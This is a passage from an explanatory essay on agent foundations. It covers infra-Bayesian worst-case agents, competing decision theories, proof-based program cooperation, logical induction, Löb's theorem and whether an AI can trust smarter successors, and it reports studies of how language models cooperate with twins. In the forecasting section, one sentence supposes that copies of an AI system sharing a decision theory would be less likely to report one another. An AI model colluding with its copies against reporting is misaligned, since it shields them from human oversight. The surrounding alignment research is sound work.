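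Infra-Bayesianism's guarantee still requires the set to contain the true environment, so it weakens the realizability assumption without eliminating it. But the agent only needs a correct partial description, which a small agent in a large world is much more likely to have than an exact model.

Worst-case reasoners can have problems when they learn something new. Suppose a bag holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. The agent wins if it is yellow, and otherwise has to bet on red or black. A plan to bet on black wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportion, because 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow. A plan to bet on red guarantees only a 1/3 chance of winning, since there might be no yellow balls. The agent therefore plans to bet on black.

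It then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it works out the worst case again using this information, black guarantees nothing, because there might be no black balls, while red still guarantees 1/3. The agent would therefore abandon its plan, even though the plan already accounted for the ball not being yellow.

Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by keeping track of what they would have won in the cases they have ruled out. Each member of the set gives a policy the value

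λ × E[f] + b

where f is the reward, E averages over the cases that are still possible, λ is a weight, and b is the reward from the cases that are not. If the bag has no black balls, a bet on black now loses, but b is 2/3 because the yellow balls would have won. With b included, black again guarantees 2/3 and red 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan.

### The first working agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) describes the first agent built to learn and act this way. At each step, the agent calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a list, follows the best and updates its set. The sets can be infinite, but the program stores only their corner points because the other points never determine the worst case.

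Most of the experiments use bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between levers, or arms, that pay out with different probabilities. Aryal and colleagues first gave their agent a set with a single member, and the agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian, as the theory predicts.

In another experiment, the first arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change at every step, possibly under an adversary's control. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.3 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always chooses the first arm. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, so this experiment mostly shows that a badly chosen prior can do harm. They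 also ran a Newcomb-like problem, in which the environment responds to a prediction of the agent's policy. The agent chose the best policy, but they had told it exactly how the environment worked.

In the most informative experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent had to learn which arm was better. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1000. The Bayesian agent started with a specific probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no such probability and considered the worst case, though it used ordinary probabilities to learn about the arms.

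| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with the right prior in the risky worlds and did far better than a Bayesian that wrongly thought the risk was small. Thompson sampling hardly helped the mistaken Bayesian, whose median regret was still 595.2.

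### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The fourth row of the table supports the most common objection to worst-case rules, that they give up too much reward. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds an average of 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. The agent almost never used the better arm, although 99% of the worlds were safe.

An ordinary Bayesian could also have avoided most of the disasters with a slightly more cautious prior. The regrets in the table imply that each pull of the trapped arm had about a 1% chance of losing 1,000. At those odds, the better arm stops being worth the risk once the agent assigns more than a 4% probability to a risky world. A Bayesian that started at 10% would therefore also have avoided that arm after learning which one it was. The experiment shows that worst-case planning protects an agent from a very bad prior,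 but designers who know which disaster to fear can often get the same protection by choosing a better prior.

Infra-Bayesianism has a partial answer. It lets an agent combine worst cases with ordinary probabilities, so the agent is cautious only to the extent that it has no good basis for a probability. Suppose the agent in the coin example is 90% sure that the coin lands heads exactly 75% of the time, and for the remaining 10% knows only that the chance is between 25% and 75%. The worst-case expected value of a bet on heads is then 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, which beats the safe option, so the agent bets.

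How well this works depends on the choice of sets. If a set includes a world where every action leads to the same disaster, all policies have the same worst case and the rule doesn't favor any of them. If a set is too narrow, it may leave out the true world, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Aryal and colleagues could write down sensible sets because their problems had a few arms and no lasting states. They leave open how to extend the method to large sets of hypotheses and continuous environments, both of which an agent in the real world would need to handle.

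## Decision theory when others can predict the agent

Meulemans and colleagues designed agents that cooperate with copies of themselves because they treat their own choices as evidence about what the copies will do. Whether this is rational depends on what makes one action better than another, which is hard to define for an agent that is part of the world it models.

A deterministic program gives only one output for each input. Suppose the delivery robot runs such a program, and on today's input it takes the short road. To choose the best action, it should compare this with what would happen if it took the long road. But the program can't output "long road" on today's input, any more than a working calculator can give a different answer to 6,288 + 1,048. Conditional probability doesn't help if the robot already knows it will take the short road, because the probability of a late parcel given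 the long road is P(late and long road) divided by P(long road), or 0/0, which is undefined.

An engineer can avoid this problem by installing a different program in the robot and seeing what happens. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this works only because the engineer has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. The robot has to find that division while being part of the world itself.

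### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969. An agent can take either box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, while box B is opaque. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. She has now left, so the contents can't change. Should the agent take one box or two?

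The main theories all tell the agent to maximise expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use:

- **Evidential decision theory (EDT)** uses ordinary conditional probabilities. The agent asks how good the news would be if it learned that it had taken each action.
- **Causal decision theory (CDT)** counts only what the action causes. The agent imagines changing its action and the effects of that action, and keeps everything else fixed.
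- **Functional decision theory (FDT)** treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent imagines a different output, and changes everything that depends on it, including other people's predictions of it.
- **Updateless decision theory (UDT)**, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, applies to whole policies. The agent follows the policy that would have seemed best before it observed anything.

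An EDT agent values box B alone at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and both boxes at 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so it takes only box B. A CDT agent assigns some probability p to box B already being full. It values box B alone at $1,000,000p and both boxes at $1,000,000p + $1,000, so it takes both whatever p is. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves box B empty, so the agent usually gets $1,000. An FDT agent calculates the same values as the EDT agent, because the predictor's forecast comes from an accurate model of the agent's decision function. A UDT agent also takes only box B.

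*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses two more problems to distinguish FDT from its rivals. In the first, a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke because their choice doesn't cause the lesion, and the lesion doesn't predict their choice by modelling their reasoning. Some versions of EDT also permit smoking, but they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

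In the second problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor filled box B only if she expected the agent to leave box A behind if it saw that both were full. CDT and EDT agents that see the million dollars take both boxes, because they can see that this gets them $1,000 more. An FDT agent takes only box B, because agents with that policy nearly always find it full.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
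|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |

UDT gives the same answer as FDT in the transparent boxes problem. Because UDT emphasizes policies, it also lets an agent keep secrets, as a card game from Demski and Garrabrant shows. Alice draws a high or low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who understands perfectly how she reasons. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she has a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has one. That policy costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing a card costs her 25 cents, so a UDT agent hides even a low card.

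This requires an earlier self that could foresee every situation. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an agent smaller than its world can do that, because it will have to think of new possibilities as it goes along.

### Playing against a copy

Suppose two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

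A CDT agent assigns probability q to its copy cooperating. Cooperating is worth 3q, and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, so the agent defects whatever it believes about its copy. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each.

An agent that treats the two choices as linked considers only the outcomes in which they match, so it compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates. If the other player is only similar and makes the same choice with probability r, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r. Cooperating is better when r is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. An EDT agent can use this calculation regardless of why the choices match, but an FDT agent uses it only if they match because both players compute the same function or one models the other.

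Larger groups need a closer resemblance. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium for agents that expect others to change strategy with them. Let b be the probability that each other player would make the same change. In a symmetric game with n players, each player's payoff in equilibrium is at most

R × (1 − b^(n − 1))

below the best they could get by all acting alike, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. In the game above, R is 5, so two players with b = 0.95 get at least 2.75 each. With eleven players and the same b, the possible loss rises to 40% of the payoff range.

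### Programs that read each other's code

Agents with different designs can't rely on being copies, but they might be able to inspect each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied programs that read each other's source code and then play the game once.

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own. If both players submit CliqueBot, neither can gain by submitting something else, so the pair is a program equilibrium. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code would make such programs defect. If the programs simulated each other instead, neither would ever finish.

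Barasz and colleagues use proofs to avoid both problems. Their FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise.

When FairBot plays itself, both copies cooperate, although mutual defection also seems consistent. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code guarantees that if P has a proof, P is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this conditional can also prove P. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so it cooperates too.

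As long as its formal system proves only true statements, FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Its weakness is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect and get 5. PrudentBot cooperates only if FairBot's condition is met and it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other. The table gives each program's payoff against four opponents.

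| Program | Exact copy | Rewritten copy | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

These programs can work in limited time. A FairBot that checks only proofs up to a certain length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. But Barasz and colleagues found no satisfactory sense in which any program of this kind is best. The cooperation result also assumes that each player knows the code it reads is the code its opponent will run. Today's AI agents are large neural networks, and nobody knows how to prove comparable statements about their choices.

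### The five-and-ten problem

FairBot only has to prove what its opponent will do. Demski and Garrabrant use a simple choice to show that an agent can go badly wrong when it uses proofs to compare its own actions.

An agent can take $5 or $10, and it knows its own source code and the rules of its world. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

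Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If P has a proof, the agent will find it and take the $5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets $5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this conditional itself, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. It then takes the $5, even though P's claim about the $10 is true only because the agent doesn't take it.

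More thinking doesn't help, because the agent finds the misleading proof by searching longer. Changing the search order can help. An agent that starts with short proofs will take the $10 in this simple world, but in a more complicated world the misleading proof may be the shortest.

Adding a little uncertainty often fails too. Suppose an agent always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects turning right to be disastrous, and may keep turning left only because of this belief. Designers could force the agent to try each action occasionally at random, which would let it learn from experience. But random trials don't show the agent what happens when others can predict its actions. An employer who understands a security guard would notice a policy of stealing before hiring the guard, but could not predict a rare, random theft.

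Another remedy is for the agent to "play chicken with the universe" by immediately taking any action it proves it won't take. If its formal system is sound, it can never prove such a thing, so it can't dismiss the $10 in this way. Benson-Tilsen proves in *UDT with Known Search Order* that for one class of simple agents, this trick is the only way to guarantee the best behaviour.

The general problem is to define logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a fixed algorithm gave an output it does not give. Suppose algorithm A, on input x, outputs a. For every other action b, a solution must specify the expected utility if A(x) were b and which other facts would change, such as what copies of A choose and what predictors forecast. But "A(x) = b" is a contradiction, so in standard logic every statement follows from it, including both "box B is full" and "box B is empty".

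Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses one approach based on proof search and another based on graphs. Proof search runs into misleading proofs like the one above. The graph approach, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to define FDT, needs a diagram showing which facts depend on the algorithm's output. The calculation is straightforward given the diagram, but nobody has a general method for working out the diagram from observation. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

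### What a settled theory would predict

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that aligning AI systems smarter than people requires work on decision theory, because neither causal decision theory (CDT) nor evidential decision theory (EDT) is a suitable ideal for such systems to approximate. Some conditional forecasts are possible even without a finished theory.

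Suppose a CDT agent that can rewrite itself learns on Monday that a predictor will study it on Tuesday and offer it Newcomb's boxes on Wednesday. If it rewrites itself on Monday to take one box, this causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. By CDT's own standard, the change raises the agent's expected payoff by $979,000, from $11,000 to $990,000. But if the predictor had already studied the agent on Sunday, the change couldn't affect the prediction, so the agent would keep taking both boxes. A superintelligence that started with CDT would therefore probably come to act much like an FDT agent, but only towards predictors that studied it after the change.

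Instances of the same system would cooperate with each other if they used EDT or FDT, and defect if they used CDT. Such cooperation could prevent destructive conflicts, but it would also make the instances less likely to report one another.

Threats are harder to forecast. An FDT agent has a reason to refuse blackmail, because a blackmailer who foresees the refusal won't make the threat. How well refusing works depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts the agent. Suppose paying costs $1, exposure costs the equivalent of $1,000,000, and the blackmailer makes a threat only when she expects payment. If she is wrong with probability e, always refusing costs 1,000,000e dollars on average, and always paying costs 1 − e dollars. Refusing is better only if she makes fewer than about one mistake in a million predictions. A superintelligence might be that predictable to another superintelligence,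 but probably not to a human criminal.

Bargaining is the least settled problem in this area. Suppose two programs can share $100 if they agree how to split it. Either program could insist on at least $60, and the other would then do best to accept $40. If both insist on $60, they get nothing. Reading each other's code lets them enforce an agreement but doesn't determine which one they reach.

### Philosophers' objections

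FDT has had some success in academic philosophy. *The Journal of Philosophy* published a defense of it, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020). But many decision theorists think it gives absurd advice.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) imagines an agent choosing between two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because she simulated the agent and concluded it would take Right. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. An FDT agent takes Left, even though it can see the bomb. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must tell an agent to choose the better outcome when the agent knows exactly what each action will bring.

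Abram Demski replied that this is like criticising a gambler for losing a bet that had excellent odds. An agent with a policy of taking Left almost never sees a bomb and saves $100. At those odds, the policy is worth it unless burning to death is worse than losing 10^26 dollars. Another reader noted that the agent looking at the bomb might be the predictor's simulation. A selfish agent would ignore that possibility, since a simulation has nothing to lose, but UDT makes the agent care about its copies.

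MacAskill judges an act after the agent has seen the bomb, while Demski judges a policy beforehand. Both judgements can be correct. The policy matters more for forecasting, because engineers, and agents that rewrite themselves, choose how an agent will decide before it faces a particular problem.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) questions the claim that FDT agents do better. He points out that anyone who can see a million dollars in box B gets more by taking both boxes. He also describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. The man values existing, and he probably would not exist if FDT recommended against having children. Following FDT, he therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his position has a better life.

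Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is superior only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour, not on how it reaches its decisions. This rules out a world that punishes agents simply for using FDT. In a reply to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a reader points out that someone could construct such a world for any decision theory. One might also exclude Schwarz's example, because the father's behaviour matters too. But MacAskill objects that FDT's supporters can't say precisely which problems are fair. Demski answers that UDT has a precise standard in single-player games, where it gives the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior. This standard doesn't cover games with several players, which matter most for forecasts about bargaining.

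MacAskill also argues that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might display a minus sign wherever an ordinary one would not, and omit it wherever an ordinary one would show it. The two machines compute the same function if the sign means "positive" on the foreign one, and different functions if it means "negative". Demski concedes that this is a big challenge, but thinks that theories of consciousness need an answer to the same question. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, lists the missing account of logically impossible suppositions as a separate challenge for FDT. The missing account is the more damaging weakness, because without it FDT gives no definite advice in difficult cases.

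Schwarz proposes instead to make agents cooperative by changing what they care about. In the copy dilemma, suppose each player values the other's payoff as much as its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6, mutual defection 2, and any mixed outcome 5. Cooperation is better whatever the other player does, so even a CDT agent cooperates. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. That is less reassuring for AI systems, since people can copy a program and run it in advance to see what it will do.

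### How language models answer

DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and others, measures how AI systems reason about these problems. It has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what CDT recommends in a given case, and another 130 about a model's own attitudes. According to Epoch AI, random guessing would score 40% on the questions with correct answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly.

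A model can understand every theory without favouring any of them, so the attitude questions are more relevant to forecasts. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding, from its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tend to favour EDT more. But EDT and FDT agree on most of these questions, so the scores are poor evidence for choosing between them. Cooper reviewed 17 questions where Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the EDT answer, and FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of them.

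Models don't always act on the theory they seem to favour. In an informal 2025 test, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, models took one box but seemed less willing to cooperate with a twin. In a more systematic study, Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models cooperated more as similarity rose, and always cooperated once it reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.

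The models' written reasoning suggests that most cooperated because they thought it would benefit them, and rarely out of concern for total welfare. They often assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating then yields 3r in expectation and defecting yields 1, so r only has to exceed 1/3 for cooperating to be better. Some of the cooperation had a weaker basis, since three models often cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores based on random noise. Superintelligences might estimate similarity much better, but these results are a poor guide to how they would do it.

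Training can also change a model's decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment on Kimi K2.6. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. The researchers ran the model 16 times on each problem, scored each run against the others, and reinforced runs that scored above the group's average. If eight of the 16 runs cooperate, a cooperator averages about −0.07 and a defector about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, although every run would score higher if all cooperated than if all defected.

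After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory (CDT) the correct theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential decision theory (EDT) to CDT and two moved the other way. Kimi also agreed in 18 of 20 trials that cooperating with a twin was irrational, up from none before training. Companies are unlikely to train models on such pure examples, and nobody has a good estimate of how strong the effect would be in ordinary training with many agents.

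## Limited reasoning and trust in smarter successors

An agent that bases its choice on what a copy of it will do has to estimate a program's output before the program has finished running. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish this kind of uncertainty from the ordinary kind with the example of someone predicting a computer's output. If the output depends on a coin toss they didn't see, they have to find out how the coin landed. If they instead know that the computer works out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even, but haven't done the calculation, their uncertainty is logical, and they could remove it by thinking for longer, without observing anything new.

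### The 87,653rd digit of pi

Someone who hasn't calculated a particular digit of pi would sensibly give it a 10% chance of being a 7, but probability theory doesn't allow this. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. The definition of pi and the rules of arithmetic imply this, so anyone who is certain of them must also be certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning forces the probability down to 0. A perfect Bayesian can be unsure how a coin will land, but never what a program will output if it knows the code and input. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem as early as 1950.

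The usual argument for the laws of probability has the same problem. People who break these laws are vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that they would accept but together guarantee a loss. Yet a bookmaker can do this to anyone who knows less mathematics. For example, a bookmaker who has calculated that the digit isn't a 7 can charge 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, and be certain of keeping the money. Only a reasoner that already knew every consequence of its beliefs would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues still use betting to test how good reasoning is, but they limit how much the bookmaker can compute.

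### A market in mathematical statements

"Logical Induction" describes a market in mathematical sentences, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner sets the prices each day, and a price of 10 cents means it gives the sentence a 10% probability. A theorem prover works slowly through possible proofs and lists the theorems it proves. The reasoner tries to set good prices for sentences before the prover reaches them.

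Traders try to profit from the reasoner's mistakes. A trader is a polynomial-time program that writes a trading strategy for each day, so the number of steps it takes on day n can grow like n² or n³, but not like 2^n. On day 100, n³ is one million, while 2^n is more than 10^30.

A trader can make money without knowing which sentences are true. If shares in sentence A cost 20 cents and shares in sentence B cost 30 cents, it can buy ten of each for $5. Once the prover shows that at least one of A and B is true, the shares are worth at least $10 together, even if nobody ever proves either sentence.

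Garrabrant and colleagues judge a trader by valuing its holdings under every combination of truth values that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover lists the sentence on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $4.50. By day 1,000 it is $500 ahead, and it gains another 50 cents every day.

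A reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit its prices in this way. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this standard. Their algorithm combines the traders into a single firm, which takes on more of them each day and gives each a limited budget. Each day, the algorithm searches for prices at which the firm can gain so little that its total gains stay limited forever. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no trader can.

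Such prices always exist because traders' orders have to change continuously with the price. Without this requirement, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" when it was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, and would profit at every price. A trader whose orders change continuously from buying to selling must place no order at some price in between, and the reasoner can set that price.

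### What the criterion implies

Many properties follow from this one criterion, because a reasoner that lacked them would give some trader a way to profit:

- Each price settles down. If one swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.
- In the limit, prices obey the laws of probability. Every theorem ends up at $1, and sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor refute end up strictly between $0 and $1.
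- The inductor learns patterns before the prover can confirm them. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no proof covers all inputs at once. The inductor eventually becomes nearly certain of this for the nth input by day n, however long it would take to run the program.
- If the digits of pi really are hard to predict, the inductor learns to give each distant digit a 10% chance of being a 7.
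- It learns what its own current beliefs are. For sentences like the one about its own price, its price approaches 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the third property to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan. After Hardy had verified enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims, he had good reason to believe the next one before anyone proved it.

All of this may take a very long time. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem and every price below $1, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. A sentence that is not a theorem settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. A program could then decide whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. Logicians have proved that no program can decide this for every sentence, so no program can calculate the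 deadlines. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

A logical inductor doesn't choose actions or what to think about, and an agent that needed to predict one program couldn't focus it on that program. Logical induction also leaves open decision theory's problem of logical counterfactuals. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this problem with Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly say that if the theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, anyone who assumes it is false can derive every statement, including 1 = 2. An inductor might give sensible answers to such questions until the proof is found, but nobody has proved that it would.

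Logical induction shows that neither self-reference nor unprovable statements prevent a machine from having well-behaved beliefs about mathematics and itself. It gives almost no information about how good a superintelligence's estimates would be after a given amount of computation.

### A successor that nobody can check move by move

In 1965, Good also suggested that machines able to improve themselves could set off an "intelligence explosion", an idea Soares and Fallenstein cite in their agenda. Each machine in such a process would have to decide whether to switch on something smarter than itself. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on how to make an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable. They called this reasoning Vingean reflection, after the Vingean principle.

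Suppose agent A takes an action only after proving from a set of axioms T that the action is safe. A is considering whether to switch on a successor, B, which follows the same rule with the same axioms but can find much longer proofs. A can't list B's future actions, but it can prove that whatever B does, there will be a proof in T that the action is safe. To approve B, A still has to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe". Löb's theorem stops A from taking this step for actions it can't check itself, even though A relies on T for everything it does.

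### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, if the theory T proves □P → P, where □P means "T proves P", then T proves P. The theorem helps programs cooperate by proof in the prisoner's dilemma, but it is an obstacle for an agent that wants to trust a successor.

The proof uses a sentence G that is equivalent to "if T proves G, then P". Any sufficiently strong set of axioms has sentences like this.

1. If T proves G, it also proves that it proves G. Combining the two, it proves P. T can follow this argument itself, so it proves □G → □P.
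2. Suppose T also proves □P → P. Then it proves □G → P.
3. This is equivalent to G, so T has proved G.
4. T can verify that it has proved G, so it proves □G. By step 2, it proves P.

Besides G, the argument needs only three basic rules about provability. Bailitis derived the theorem from these in 20 lines of code for Coq, a program that checks proofs.

If P is a false statement such as 0 = 1, any system that proves "if 0 = 1 is provable in this system, then 0 = 1" also proves 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true. In A's case, P is "this action of B's is safe". A can prove "if B proves P, then P is true" only if A can already prove P. So A can approve only actions it could have checked without B, and it gains nothing from B's greater intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle.

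### Running out of axioms

A could use stronger axioms than B. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, because it has the missing step as an axiom. Likewise, let T₂ be T₁ plus the assumption that everything T₁ proves is true. An agent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁.

But every successor then has weaker axioms than the agent that built it, so it can prove less however fast it thinks, even though it is supposed to be smarter. A chain that starts at T₁₀₀ ends after 100 successors with an agent that uses plain T and can't approve another of its own kind.

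Designers could instead stop requiring the agent to prove that its successor is safe, and program it to build only successors that follow the same rule and use T. The chain could then continue indefinitely, and people who trusted T would have some reason to trust every agent in it. However, no agent could adopt better axioms, even if it discovered that T was inadequate. The agents would also be obeying a restriction that their own reasoning couldn't justify.

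Theorists have also found a version that leaves the number of remaining layers unspecified, so every agent in the chain can use the same axioms. Their proofs covered agents that seek a good enough outcome or improve on a fallback plan. An agent that maximises expected utility needs a different approach.

### Trust without certainty

People often trust a source without already believing what it will tell them. Someone can give an unfamiliar digit of pi a 10% chance of being a 7 and still be almost sure that if a good calculator shows a 7, the digit is a 7. Löb's theorem rules this out for a system that reasons only by proof, because trusting a future proof of P requires having a proof of P now. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning.

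Also in 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues described a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradicting itself. It avoids the paradoxes by allowing for a tiny error in what it knows about its own beliefs, but no real computer could run it.

Logical inductors achieve something similar with a program that can run, at least in principle. Over time, the probability an inductor gives a sentence gets close to the probability it expects to give it later. This alone wouldn't be enough for trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that gives a sentence a 50% chance of being true but expects to become certain of the wrong answer when it learns the right one. The average probability it expects to give the sentence later is still 50%, but it would be foolish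 to rely on its future self.

The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, if an inductor supposes that its later probability for a sentence will be above p, its current probability for the sentence, given that supposition, should be at least p. For example, if it gives a 20% chance that it will later be more than 90% sure of some sentence, it must give at least about an 18% chance that this will happen and the sentence is true.

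The theorem has to blur the threshold slightly, or it would fail for the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below 90%". If the inductor were certain that its later probability would be above 90%, it would also be certain that the sentence was false.

Logical induction comes closest to solving this problem for beliefs, because an inductor can trust a later self that has enormously more computing power. On day n, it can trust the prices it will set on day 2^n, even though it has no time to compute them yet. But the guarantee holds only in the limit and covers only later stages of the same algorithm, so an agent can't apply it directly to a successor with a new architecture. A successor with excellent beliefs could also still have bad goals.

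### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* asks how an agent can be sure that the agents it creates will keep goals like its own. A property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no reason to change it in itself or its successors. Causal decision theory doesn't tile, because an agent that uses it would rewrite itself if it expected to meet a predictor.

Demski and colleagues look for decision theories that do tile. They study two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT). In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that every action that changes the agent has a harmless imitation. A robot that could alter its own circuits with a soldering iron, for example, could also just pretend to. If only outward behaviour affects utility, the agent can do equally well by pretending and then acting as the altered agent would have. It therefore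 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

This is a weak kind of trust, because the agent has already chosen every future action. In UDT 1.0, the agent chooses one action at a time without knowing what it will choose in other situations, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent twice to press a red or green button, erasing its memory in between but telling it which attempt it is on. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability q, it expects to get 5q dollars from pressing red and 10(1 − q) dollars from pressing green. It therefore presses red whenever q exceeds 2/3, even though pressing green both times would pay twice as much as pressing red both times.

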